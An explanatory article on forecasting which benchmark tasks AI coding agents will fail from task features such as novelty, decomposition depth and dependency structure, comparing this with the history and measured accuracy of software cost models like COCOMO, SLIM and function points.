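# Predicting which tasks AI agents will fail from features of the task

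## What it means to predict an agent's failure before it tries

An AI agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory. With these, the agent can read files, run commands, look at the results and try again, often for dozens of steps. Developers and safety evaluators measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used, has 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. In each task, the agent receives a description of a bug and a copy of the code. Tests that the agent cannot see then check its fix.

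Running an agent through such a benchmark is expensive. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of one run of SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. Newer figures are higher. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 costs of $715 to $935 for three frontier models on the same 500 tasks, and $2,270 for the most expensive of the three on the sister benchmark SWE-bench Multimodal. A single attempt is fairly cheap. The 21,730 attempts in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. But a team tuning an agent repeats the whole run after each change to the prompt, scaffold or model, so the total cost grows.

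A run usually yields an average score, which doesn't show which tasks the agent failed. Lee, Jung and Nam (2026) point out in *DARE* that two agents with the same score may solve different tasks. For example, two agents might both score 50%, with one failing every task that touches several files and the other failing every task that involves an obscure library. Their scores wouldn't help someone choose between them for a job that spans several files.

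Evaluators would like to predict which tasks an agent will fail by looking at properties of the tasks themselves. Software cost models such as COCOMO have done something similar for human programming projects since the 1970s. For agents, three properties are natural candidates. Novelty is how much a task differs from what the agent has seen in training or can look up. Decomposition depth is the number of subtasks the agent must complete in sequence. Dependency structure is which parts of a task constrain other parts or need their results.

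### Rollouts and pass rates

A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at a task. Anthropic calls this a "trial" and runs several per task because a model's output varies between runs. The pass rate is the share of a task's rollouts that succeed.

Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, computed a single agent's pass rates on 45,769 programming tasks, with an average of 4.8 rollouts per task. The agent succeeded in every rollout on 49.8% of the tasks and in none on 32.5%. On the other 17.7%, it succeeded in some rollouts and failed in others, and nobody could predict which from the properties of the task. The true share of such tasks is probably larger, since an agent that succeeds four times in five will still succeed five times in a row about a third of the time. The best possible prediction is therefore often a probability,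 and even a forecaster who knew every pass rate exactly would be wrong about many individual rollouts.

### Difficulty is relative to an agent

Lee and colleagues define a task's difficulty as the share of agents attempting it that failed. This number depends on which agents are included, and it falls as agents improve. The ranking of tasks by difficulty is more stable. Lee and colleagues split 125 agents with complete results on SWE-bench Verified into two groups by the company behind the model, then by scaffold, by date and by overall score. For each split, they ranked the tasks separately for the two groups. The rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. So predictions of which tasks are harder can largely carry over from one group of agents to another, at least on this benchmark. Predicting how often a given agent will fail also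 requires information about the agent.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, handles the two together. Its simplest version gives each agent one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty, both on the same scale, and links them by the equation

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On a task of difficulty 2, an agent of ability 1 succeeds 27% of the time and an agent of ability 3 succeeds 73% of the time. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, set zero at the average ability of their agents.

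Researchers estimate these numbers from a table with a row for each agent, a column for each task, and a success or failure for each task an agent has attempted. A fitting procedure then finds an ability for each agent and a difficulty for each task that make the recorded results probable. Unlike a plain failure rate, the fitted difficulty takes into account which agents attempted the task. If only weak agents attempted it, their low ability explains part of their failure, so the task does not look harder than it is.

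Describing each task's difficulty with one number is a simplification, because it implies that the order of difficulty is the same for every agent. Al-Haque and Johnson give a reason to doubt this. Their agent did worse in repositories with many top-level folders, which may reflect how it searches for files, and an agent that searches differently might not have this problem. Lee and colleagues' correlations suggest that the simplification does little harm to a broad ranking, though it could still be badly wrong about a particular agent on a particular task.

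A task that no agent has attempted has no fitted difficulty. Ge and colleagues estimate its difficulty from its features, which are numerical or categorical properties of the task. They fit a linear formula that predicts the fitted difficulties of attempted tasks from their features, apply it to the new task, and put the result into the equation above along with the ability of a known agent.

### Before, during and after a rollout

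Krsteski and Meyer group methods of estimating difficulty by when the evidence becomes available. After a rollout, an evaluator can use pass rates, the number of steps or the time taken. They also put human completion time in this group, because someone has to do the task before anyone can record the time.

A prediction made during a rollout is based on the agent's behaviour so far. Shi and colleagues train one classifier to recognise coming success and another to recognise coming failure, and stop the run as soon as either classifier's confidence is high enough. They describe a 45-step rollout in which the agent made its only change to the source code, a correct one, at step 23 and spent the remaining steps testing. Stopping there would have saved about half the steps, but the agent would still have run the first half. Across three benchmarks, the method cut only 13% to 26% of all steps.

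An advance prediction, made before any agent has attempted the task, could save the whole rollout. It also has the least to go on, as the set-up of Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, makes plain. They asked models to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. Before the attempt, the estimating model had the task description and could read the code, but could not change or run it. During the attempt it also had the agent's steps up to the quarter, half and three-quarter marks, and afterwards it had the finished repair. (The extra information did not clearly improve the estimates.)

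A prediction is made in advance if it uses no attempts at the task being predicted. Nearly all predictors learn from rollouts on other tasks, and it matters whether those tasks come from the same benchmark or different ones. Some methods make only part of their prediction in advance. Lee and colleagues rank new tasks by features alone, but then use two agents' results on those same tasks to set the level of the predicted failure rates, so only the ranking is an advance prediction.

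The prediction also has to use less compute than the rollouts it replaces. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that running a benchmark of 100 tasks ten times each takes about 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Computing the features they use for prediction takes about 4 million tokens for the same tasks.

### Features that need the reference solution

Many features in published predictors come from the reference solution, the known correct answer to a task. In programming benchmarks this is usually a human developer's fix for the bug, also called the gold patch. Ge and colleagues order feature sources by how widely available they are, and the table below follows that order.

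| Source | Examples of features | Benchmark designer has it | User with a fresh task has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | Length; whether it includes an error message | Yes | Yes |
| Existing code | Number of files; depth of folders | Yes | Yes |
| Tests | Number of tests; what they check | Yes | Sometimes |
| Reference solution | Lines deleted; number of separate edits | Often | No |

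Benchmark designers can use all four rows. Someone about to give an agent a new task can normally use only the first two, because the solution doesn't exist yet. Al-Haque and Johnson count the deleted lines and separate edits in the gold patch. Lee and colleagues use 151 features, of which 46 describe the size and structure of the reference change and 29 describe the tests, so they aim their method at people who build and run benchmarks.

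A user can guess how many files a repair will touch, but the guess may be wrong. The accuracy a study achieves with the true number is therefore weak evidence of how accurate predictions from a guessed number would be. The reference solution, or gold patch, is also only one person's answer. Al-Haque and Johnson acknowledge that a task with a simple gold patch may require complicated reasoning, and vice versa.

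A reader can roughly judge a task's novelty from its description. Its decomposition depth (how many steps it takes) and dependency structure (which steps depend on one another) may become clear only once somebody has solved it.

### Scoring a prediction

AUC is one of the two most common measures in the research. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose two rollouts succeed, with predicted scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two fail, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. That makes four pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher score in three of the four pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor has an AUC of 1.

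Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same tasks, and ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for an exact match. Suppose a predictor orders four tasks from easiest to hardest as A, B, C, D, and the agents' results give A, C, B, D. B and C are each one place out. The usual formula, Spearman's, is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank and n is the number of tasks. Here S is 2 and n is 4, so the correlation is 0.8.

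Krsteski and Meyer show that AUC can be high even when the predictor has no information about the tasks. If a strong agent solves 80% of a benchmark and a weak one solves 20%, a predictor that ignores the tasks and always gives the strong agent the higher score reaches an AUC of 0.80, counting ties as half. In data from 17 benchmarks, Krsteski and Meyer gave every task the same difficulty and still obtained an AUC of 0.715. An AUC therefore means little unless it is compared with that of a predictor with no task features on the same data.

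Rank correlation between tasks avoids this problem but ignores how far the predicted pass rates are from the real ones. If three tasks have predicted pass rates of 90%, 80% and 70% and real rates of 30%, 20% and 10%, the rank correlation is a perfect 1. Such forecasts are good enough for picking out the hardest tasks in a set, but not for deciding whether a particular rollout is worth paying for.

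### Failures that do not come from lack of ability

An agent can fail because of bad luck, because the task is impossible, or because the tests are wrong. Repeated rollouts account for luck but not for the other two causes, which are more common than one might expect. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs but the description covers only one. The engineers examined only tasks with frequent failures, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the faulty tasks they found make up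 about 82 of its 500 tasks.

OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair passes.

Simple screening catches part of this. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) runs each task's reference solution against the tests and removes the task if the solution fails or the test results are inconsistent. The `get_annotation` task would pass this check because its reference solution uses the expected name.

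Krsteski and Meyer note that fitted difficulty includes the effects of all these faults, because the statistical model uses only successes and failures. This is not a drawback for forecasting benchmark scores, since broken tests lower those scores too. But it is a serious one for learning what agents cannot do, because a predictor trained on such data may partly be learning to recognise bad tests. For example, the tests for one task from the Django web framework require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not ask for. Krsteski and Meyer's features put the task at about average difficulty for SWE-bench Verified, yet only 9% of attempts succeeded. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved it anyway, and that its written reasoning referred to the parameter from a later version of Django.

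## How software cost models turn project features into an estimate

In 1976 Robert Walquist, a general manager at the American aerospace company TRW, had to sign proposals that committed the company to software budgets of over $50 million. The best experts available had agreed on the figures, but nobody could tell him why the software would cost $50 million rather than $30 million or $100 million. He asked Barry Boehm, who worked at TRW, to find a better method. This account comes from *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (Menzies, Yang and colleagues, 2016), which Boehm co-wrote.

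Some early formulas multiplied a program's size by a single complexity rating. *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation* (Boehm and Valerdi, 2008) describes two problems with this. The rating was subjective. Moving a project from the 80th to the 60th percentile of complexity roughly halved the estimate, and there was no objective way to choose between the two ratings. Some organisations also found that they wrote their most complex software faster than the rest because they gave it to their best people, so a formula that rates only the job will get such cases wrong.

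Boehm's team therefore used a longer list of cost drivers, which are rated features that raise or lower the estimate. Some describe the product and others the people building it. The team worked out how much each driver mattered from expert meetings, earlier research and TRW's records. Boehm published the result in 1981 as the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, along with data on 63 projects. About 35 came from software engineering courses and the rest from TRW.

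This first version, now called COCOMO 81, sorted projects into three classes, each with its own exponent for size. The exponent was 1.05 for "organic" projects, 1.12 for "semidetached" and 1.20 for "embedded". *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes* (Boehm, Clark and colleagues, 1995) describes embedded projects as having fewer precedents and tighter constraints than the others. The model therefore included novelty, but only in three coarse steps. For a program of 100,000 lines, moving a project to the next class changed the estimate by about 40%. COCOMO II, which researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) calibrated on 161 projects, replaced the classes with five separate ratings.

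### The COCOMO II formula

The formula has two parts:

effort = A × size^E × (product of 17 effort multipliers)

E = B + 0.01 × (sum of 5 scale factors)

Effort is in person-months of 152 working hours and includes management and documentation as well as programming. Size is in thousands of lines of code. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives A as 2.94 and B as 0.91. The formula estimates how much work it takes to finish a project, not the chance that the project will fail.

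To use it, an estimator works out the size, then rates the five scale factors and adds up their values to get the exponent E. The estimator raises the size to the power E and multiplies by A to get a basic estimate, then rates the other 17 drivers and multiplies the basic estimate by the number for each rating.

The ratings run from "very low" through "nominal" to "extra high", although many drivers lack one or two of the levels. A multiplier's nominal rating is 1.00, which leaves the estimate unchanged. For example, a team of analysts at the 55th percentile of ability is rated nominal. The multiplier is 1.42 for a team at the 15th percentile and 0.71 for one at the 90th, so the weaker team needs twice the effort for the same program.

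Some ratings rest on measurements, such as yearly staff turnover, but others need judgement. To rate product complexity, the estimator compares the planned software with descriptions in five areas, including calculations, data management and user interfaces, and takes a "subjective weighted average" (the manual's term). Two estimators could reasonably disagree, and rating complexity one step above nominal adds 17% to the estimate.

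An organisation can also adjust A to its own past projects, and the manual recommends using at least five. For each project, the organisation divides the actual effort by what the formula gives without A. The geometric mean of these ratios becomes the new A. In the manual's invented example, eight projects give an A of 2.62 instead of 2.94.

### Novelty, depth and dependency in the ratings

The COCOMO II factor closest to novelty is precedentedness, a scale factor that runs from "thoroughly familiar" (0.00) to "thoroughly unprecedented" (6.20). To rate it, the estimator considers how well the organisation understands the product's aims, how much experience it has with related systems, whether new hardware is being developed at the same time, and how much the project needs new algorithms or architectures.

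Three of COCOMO II's multipliers also measure novelty, but relative to the team doing the work. They rate its experience with the type of application, with the platform (the hardware and software the program runs on), and with the programming language and tools. Together, they make the estimate three times as high for a team with two months' experience or less in all three as for a team with six years'. This effect is far larger than that of precedentedness at ordinary project sizes.

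No driver measures decomposition depth. Size partly reflects it, since longer programs usually take more steps to write, and product complexity reflects a little more. The lowest complexity level describes straight-line code with a few simple branches, and the highest includes programs that schedule several resources under changing priorities. But these levels describe the software, and a program with deeply nested logic may still take few steps to write.

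Two scale factors reflect dependency structure indirectly. The first, architecture and risk resolution, measures how far the project has settled its overall design and dealt with its main risks. In the 1995 version, Boehm and colleagues defined it partly as the share of important module interfaces that the project had specified. Modules are the separate parts of a program, and an interface is the agreed way two of them exchange data. Specifying an interface lets people work on both sides without constantly checking with each other, although the dependency remains. The second factor, team cohesion, rates how well developers, customers and users work together. It concerns dependencies between people, which may have little to do with those between parts of the program.

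For each driver, the table shows how much the estimated effort rises from the lowest-effort rating to the highest-effort rating, with everything else equal. The percentages are calculated from the manual's values.

| Cost driver | Where it enters | Extra effort at 10,000 lines | Extra effort at 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedentedness | Exponent | 15% | 33% |
| Architecture and risk resolution | Exponent | 18% | 38% |
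| Team cohesion | Exponent | 13% | 29% |
| Product complexity | Multiplier | 138% | 138% |
| Experience with the application | Multiplier | 51% | 51% |

### A worked estimate

Suppose a company plans a program of 100,000 lines and every rating is nominal. The five scale factors are 3.72 for precedentedness, 3.04 for flexibility of requirements, 4.24 for architecture and risk resolution, 3.29 for team cohesion and 4.68 for process maturity, which measures how disciplined the organisation's working methods are. They add up to 18.97, so E is 0.91 + 0.1897 = 1.0997. The estimate is 2.94 × 100^1.0997, or 465 person-months.

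If the company has never built anything like this program, the scale factor for precedentedness rises from 3.72 to 6.20, E rises to 1.1245, and the estimate becomes 522 person-months. If the program is also very complex, the estimator multiplies by 1.34 and gets 699. Assigning analysts at the 75th percentile, with a multiplier of 0.85, lowers the estimate to 594. The better analysts save more effort than the novelty added, but less than the novelty and complexity added together.

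At this size, a small change in the exponent has a large effect on the estimate. The manual's introductory example also has 100,000 lines and average multipliers, but its E is 1.15, which gives 587 person-months, or about 20 people for 30 months. Raising the exponent by 0.05 adds 26% to the estimate.

The weight on precedentedness has changed over time. In the provisional 1995 model, every scale factor ran from 0 to 5, and an unprecedented project of 100,000 lines cost 26% more than a thoroughly familiar one. The 1997 calibration reduced the gap to 21%, and the 2000 calibration raised it to 33%. Novel projects cost more in all three versions, but how much more remains quite uncertain.

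### Why a scale factor differs from a multiplier

A multiplier changes the estimate by the same percentage for projects of any size, while a scale factor changes the exponent on project size, so its effect grows with size. The next table gives estimates in person-months for three levels of precedentedness, with all other ratings nominal.

| Size in lines | Thoroughly familiar | Nominal | Thoroughly unprecedented | Gap between extremes |
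|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 34 | 37 | 39 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 392 | 465 | 522 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 4,530 | 5,850 | 6,950 | 53% |

Boehm and Valerdi give the rule the modellers used to place each factor. A factor with only a local effect, such as one more line of code, adds to the size. A factor that affects the whole system goes into the exponent if it matters more on large projects than on small ones, and otherwise becomes a multiplier. Factors usually matter more on large projects because of rework. If a team misunderstands what a small program should do, it may have to rewrite one part. In a large program, other teams may already have built on that part, and they have to change their work too.

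An exponent above 1 also means that one large program takes more effort than several small ones with the same total length. With nominal ratings, ten unconnected programs of 10,000 lines would take 370 person-months, compared with 465 for a single program of 100,000 lines. The extra 95 person-months go into fitting the parts together and communicating among more people. The manual therefore tells estimators to find the effort for the total size first, divide it among the components in proportion to their length, and then apply each component's own multipliers, rather than estimate each component separately and add up the results.

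The exponent can also fall below 1. If all five scale factors have their best ratings, E is 0.91, and doubling the program's size less than doubles the effort. The estimate for 100,000 lines is then 194 person-months, compared with 832 if all five have their worst ratings.

In statistical terms, a scale factor is an interaction between two features. Taking logarithms turns the COCOMO II formula into a sum in which each multiplier adds a fixed amount and each scale factor adds an amount proportional to the logarithm of size. Ge and colleagues' linear formula for task difficulty would let novelty matter more on long tasks only if it had an extra term combining novelty with length.

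The formula does not work for very small jobs. It measures size in thousands of lines, so a 1,000-line job has a size of 1, and the scale factors have no effect because 1 raised to any power is still 1. Below 1,000 lines their effect reverses, and the formula predicts 13% less effort for an unprecedented change of 100 lines than for a familiar one. USC's researchers calibrated the model on whole projects, so its numbers should not be applied directly to the small bug fixes that make up many agent benchmarks.

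### Changing code that already exists

Most tasks in benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified involve changing existing code, and COCOMO II has a separate calculation for this. It converts the adapted code into an equivalent number of new lines, which count toward the size in the main formula.

The estimator starts with three percentages: how much of the old design will change, how much of the code will change, and how much of the usual integration and testing the result will need. The average of the three, weighted 40%, 30% and 30%, gives the basic amount of adaptation. The estimator then adds a penalty for having to understand the old code. The penalty depends on how clear the code is and how well the programmer knows it.

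For example, suppose a team adapts 20,000 lines, changing 10% of the design and 20% of the code, and needs 20% of the usual integration work. The weighted average is 16%, or 3,200 equivalent new lines. The figure stays at 3,200 for a programmer who works with the code every day. Unfamiliarity raises it, mainly when the code is hard to read. For a programmer who has never seen the code, the figure doubles to 6,400 if the code is badly structured, but rises only to 3,840 if it is very clear.

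The same part of the manual has COCOMO II's most explicit treatment of dependencies. If a program has m modules and someone changes k of them, the number of interfaces to check is

k × (m − k) + k × (k − 1) / 2

The first term counts connections between changed and unchanged modules, and the second counts connections among the changed ones. Changing 2 modules out of 10 means checking 17 of the 45 possible interfaces, so a change to 20% of the modules requires 38% of the checks. This is a worst case because it assumes that every module connects to every other, and a well-organised program has fewer connections. COCOMO II accounts for these connections only through the rating of how clear and well structured the old code is, so the estimator does not have to count them.

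### Estimating size before the code exists

Size is the most important input to COCOMO II, but the number of lines of code isn't known until the code is written. Boehm and Valerdi list "prospectiveness" among their tests of a good model, meaning that the model should avoid information available only at the end of the project. They call early estimates of line counts a major challenge under this test. Predictors of agent failure that count the lines in a reference solution have the same weakness.

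Cost estimates are least certain at the start of a project. In his article *Software Engineering Economics* (not the 1981 book of the same title), Boehm says early estimates can be off by a factor of four in either direction. The range narrows to a factor of two once the project has a basic concept, and to 1.5 once the requirements are specified in writing. Before then, the description fits many programs with different costs, and no formula can predict which one the customer will want.

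Function points, which date from work at IBM in the late 1970s, measure a program's size by what it does for its users. An analyst counts five things in the requirements and design documents: inputs, outputs, inquiries (requests that produce an immediate answer), internal files, and files shared with other systems. Each item gets points according to its type and complexity. For example, an input of average complexity gets 4 points, and an internal file of average complexity gets 10.

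A small business application with 20 inputs, 10 outputs, 10 inquiries, 5 internal files and 2 shared files, all of average complexity, has 80 + 50 + 40 + 50 + 14 = 234 function points. COCOMO II converts this total into lines of code with a standard ratio for each programming language. At 53 lines per point, the application would need about 12,400 lines of Java, and at 128 lines per point, about 30,000 lines of C. With nominal ratings, the estimate is 47 person-months in Java and 124 in C. The conversion adds error because the ratios are averages. The USC Center for Systems and Software Engineering (2016) planned a COCOMO III that would accept function points and several other measures of size directly.

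Function points suit business software, which tends to have many inputs and files but simple logic. They work less well for scientific and real-time programs, where most of the difficulty is in the internal logic. A program that reads one file and prints one number gets a low count even if the calculation is very hard.

Lawrence Putnam's Software Life-cycle Model (SLIM), also from the late 1970s, needs an estimate of size in lines of code or function points, as COCOMO II does. Boehm, Abts and Chulani explain in *Software Development Cost Estimation Approaches* that SLIM, unlike COCOMO II, summarises a project's other features in two numbers, one for productivity and one for how quickly the project adds staff. An organisation can work out both from its completed projects, or answer a questionnaire if it has no records. SLIM then spreads the effort over time along a Rayleigh curve, which rises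 to a peak and tails off gradually.

In Putnam's basic equation, effort is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the time allowed. Cutting the schedule by a quarter would more than triple the effort in Putnam's equation and increase it by 43% in COCOMO II. Allowing 30% more time would reduce effort by about two-thirds in Putnam's equation but would not change it in COCOMO II. Putnam later adjusted SLIM because longer schedules did not always reduce effort as much as the equation implied.

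## How accurate the cost models proved

Kemerer (1986), in *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models*, tested four cost models on 15 finished projects from a computer consulting firm. Most of the projects were business programs written in COBOL, and they averaged about 200,000 lines of code. COCOMO and SLIM start from the number of lines, while Function Points estimates effort directly from a function-point count. ESTIMACS, a commercial model with an unpublished formula, uses the answers to 25 questions about the software and the organisation that will use it.

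Kemerer made all the estimates after the projects had finished, so he could give COCOMO and SLIM the true line counts. This made the test easier for those two models than real use would be. He measured accuracy by relative error, which is the gap between the estimated and actual effort, divided by the actual effort. An estimate of 150 person-months for a project that took 100 has a relative error of 50%.

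| Model | Main input | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| ESTIMACS | Answers about the software and its users | 85% |
| Function Points | Function points | 103% |
| COCOMO | Lines of code | 584% |
| SLIM | Lines of code | 772% |

The COCOMO figure is for the 1981 model with 15 cost drivers, the most accurate of the versions Kemerer tried. *A Literature Survey on the Accuracy of Software Effort Estimation Models* (Arnuphaptrairong, 2016) reprints its results for each project. All 15 estimates were too high. They averaged 1,281 person-months, while the projects took an average of 219. The worst estimate was 4,249 person-months for a project that took 116. That project raises the average error a good deal, but the median error was still 300%.

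Kemerer thought ESTIMACS and Function Points did better because their developers had worked with business software like the firm's. The other two models came from different kinds of work. He concluded that before relying on a model, a company should calibrate it by fitting its constants to the company's own past projects.

To see how much calibration might help, Kemerer fitted a straight line from each model's estimates to the actual efforts. SLIM, which had the largest raw errors, then did best, explaining 88% of the variation in effort. Its estimates were far too high, but they separated large projects from small ones well. The 88% probably overstates its accuracy, because Kemerer fitted the line to the same 15 projects he used to judge it. One of those projects also took 1,107 person-months, more than three times the effort of the next largest, and a single extreme project can raise such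 a figure considerably.

### Problems with relative error

Average relative error weights overestimates more heavily than underestimates. If a project takes 100 person-months, an estimate of 50 has an error of 50% and an estimate of 200 has an error of 100%, although both are wrong by a factor of two. The error of an underestimate can't exceed 100%, because the lowest possible estimate is zero, but the error of an overestimate has no upper limit.

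A model can therefore improve its score by underestimating. Suppose that half of all projects with a certain description take 100 person-months and the other half take 300. Estimating 200 every time gives the right total but an average relative error of 67%. Estimating 100 every time lowers the average error to 33%, but a company that budgeted this way would spend twice its budget. In Kemerer's test, an estimate of zero for every project would have had an average error of exactly 100%, which is better than three of the four models.

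Martin Shepperd and Stephen MacDonell argued that researchers should instead report how a model compares with guessing. In the method, as Menzies and colleagues describe it, the guess for each project is the actual effort of another project picked at random from the same data. The model's score is its average error in person-months divided by the average error of the guesses. A perfect model scores 0%, and one that is no better than guessing scores 100%.

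The next table applies both measures to the project figures that Arnuphaptrairong reprints. Guessing misses by 224 person-months on average.

| Method | Average relative error | Average miss in person-months | Miss compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function Points | 103% | 126 | 56% |
| Zero for every project | 100% | 219 | 98% |
| COCOMO | 584% | 1,062 | 473% |

Function Points has a slightly higher relative error than always answering zero. On the other measure it is clearly useful, with a little over half the error of guessing. The errors listed for two projects are possible only if its formula gave a negative effort. COCOMO looks bad on both measures. The firm would have done much better using the effort of a randomly chosen old project as its estimate than using COCOMO without calibration.

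The comparison with guessing measures errors in person-months, so a few very large projects can decide the result.

### Whose projects to calibrate on

Arnuphaptrairong gives an extreme example of a model that needed calibration. He counted the function points in 13 programs that students had written for a master's degree, then converted the counts into hours with a published productivity rate. Every estimate was too high, and the average relative error was 1,624%. When he applied six other published formulas to the same counts, the average error ranged from 82% to 1,894%. He knew the actual hours when he compared the formulas, so the 82% doesn't show how well the method would have worked in advance.

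Uncalibrated models are not always so inaccurate. *Accuracy of Contemporary Parametric Software Estimation Models* (Toka and Turetken, 2013) tested four models on 51 projects from an international repository. The average relative error was 74% for COCOMO II, 41% for SLIM, and 36% and 34% for the commercial models SEER-SEM and TruePlanning. These figures understate the models' errors, because Toka and Turetken removed five other projects with errors above 500% and selected fairly typical projects, with 100 to 1,050 function points.

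The repository lacked much of the information that the models require. Toka and Turetken could fill in only 11 of COCOMO II's 27 inputs and set the rest to nominal. The missing inputs may have made COCOMO II less accurate, but they can't fully explain its larger error, since TruePlanning had an even smaller share of its inputs and was the most accurate.

A company with few finished projects has little data for calibrating a cost model and may have to use other companies' data. Kitchenham, Mendes and Travassos (2007), in *Cross versus Within-Company Cost Estimation Studies*, reviewed research on how much less accurate this makes the estimates. They found ten papers that compared models built from other companies' projects with models built from the company's own, seven of them with independent results. The models built from other companies' projects were as good in three of the seven and significantly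 worse in the other four. All the studies that had fewer than 20 projects from the company itself, and that predicted each one with a model built from the rest, found the company's own data better.

*Cross- vs. within-company cost estimation studies revisited* (Ferrucci, 2014) extended the review to papers from 2006 to 2013 and found eight more with usable, independent results. Three found that a company's own data gave a significantly better model, one found that other companies' data did, two found no significant difference, and two had mixed results. The pattern with small data sets didn't hold in these newer papers, where significant differences appeared in studies with more projects from the company itself.

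So a company can't assume that its own data will give a better model, or that borrowed data will be good enough. Ferrucci suggests choosing past projects for their quality and similarity to the new one, which may matter more than the number of projects. The same problem arises when researchers apply a predictor of agent failures from one benchmark to another.

### Models against expert judgement

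Many software companies ask experienced developers how long the work will take instead of using a formula. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) reviewed 16 studies that compared such judgements with models. The review classified an estimate as expert judgement if a person turned the available information into the final number by intuition, and as a model estimate if a formula did.

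Expert judgement was more accurate on average in ten of the studies and models in six, but the lead was narrow. Across the twelve studies that reported average relative error, Jørgensen calculated a mean, weighted by number of observations, of 99% for experts and 107% for models. Leaving out one laboratory study with very large errors brought both to 78%. The six field studies, which are closest to real use, split three to three, with no large differences. One of these was a Dutch survey in which the 51 organisations that used models estimated no more accurately than the 313 that didn't.

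Even a draw is surprising, because in other fields formulas usually do better than experts. The psychologist Paul Meehl collected 20 comparisons in 1954, and statistical formulas did better in most of them. Later reviews reached similar conclusions. A formula always gives the same answer to the same inputs, while people are inconsistent and give weight to irrelevant details. Jørgensen suggests that software might be different because the relation between a program's size and the effort it takes changes as tools and methods change, and because experts usually know more about a project than anyone enters into a model.

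He links these reasons to two conditions under which experts tend to do better.

Cost models may do worse against expert judgment when nobody has calibrated them to the company using them. Six studies included uncalibrated models, which did worse than the average expert in four studies, better in one, and had mixed results in one. Nine studies included models built entirely from the company's own projects or very similar ones, and these did better than the average expert in four studies, worse in two, and had mixed results in three. Jørgensen calls the connection weak, and with so few studies it could be partly due to chance.

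The second condition is that the experts know something important that the model leaves out, such as who will do the work or whether one of them has solved a similar problem before. Experts did better than the model in seven of the 12 studies where they had extra information and in three of the four where they had only the model's inputs, so these counts don't show that the information helped. The experts' errors suggest that it did. Their average relative error was 36% with extra information and 157% without it, but Jørgensen warns that the two groups of studies may have used projects of different difficulty.

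In one of the studies without extra information, five professionals estimated ten projects from a list of 37 attributes, including the true size. Their average errors ranged from 32% to 1,107%, compared with 107% for Function Points and 758% for COCOMO. The most accurate of the five compared each project with similar ones from memory. The least accurate had a background in military software and little experience of the kind of project in the test. Experts vary so much in ability that their average accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate any one of them will be.

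The comparison may also be unfair to models in a way that is hard to measure. People who believe an estimate may work harder to meet it, or cut features until the project fits it. If developers trust an expert's figure more than a model's, the expert will appear more accurate without having forecast any better.

Four of the studies combined expert estimates with model estimates. The combinations were about as accurate as the best single method, which is useful because nobody knows beforehand which method will be best.

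### The debate between Jørgensen and Boehm

In *Software Development Effort Estimation* (2009), Jørgensen and Boehm debated whether formal models or expert judgment is better for estimating the effort a software project will take. They took opposite sides on purpose, but outside the debate both favoured combining the two methods.

Jørgensen argued that companies and researchers should focus on improving expert judgement. Formal models had existed for more than 40 years and were the subject of over a thousand studies and reports, yet few companies used them. The experts in the ten studies had mostly made simple, unaided estimates, so checklists and structured group discussion could improve their estimates further. Hardly anyone had worked on such improvements. In an earlier review of 304 papers on cost estimation from 76 journals, Jørgensen and Shepperd found that only 15% analysed expert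 judgement.

Boehm replied that the experts' win in ten of 16 studies was not conclusive, especially as experiments may not resemble real projects. He argued that if most companies rely on experts, the industry's poor record reflects expert judgement. He cited surveys in which only about 30% of projects finished within their estimates, and an analysis in which just four of 50 projects came within 10%. Jørgensen agreed that experts were often wrong, but was surprised that models had not done better.

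Boehm and Jørgensen disagreed about why cost models fail. Boehm partly blamed the tests. Companies count lines of code and working hours in different ways, and he had found that one evaluation's data differed by a factor of three from data that followed COCOMO's definitions. Some evaluators had also left out the cost drivers and tested only the simplest version of the model. Jørgensen answered that if a model is so easy to misuse, a company might do better to spend its limited training time on judgement.

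Jørgensen's more basic objection was that the relation between size and effort differs between data sets and changes over time within one company. Boehm agreed and said this was why COCOMO had cost drivers. On the 63 projects in his 1981 book, the version with only size and project class came within a factor of 1.3 of the actual effort 29% of the time. Adding 15 cost drivers raised this to 78%. But Boehm built the model from these same projects, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones.

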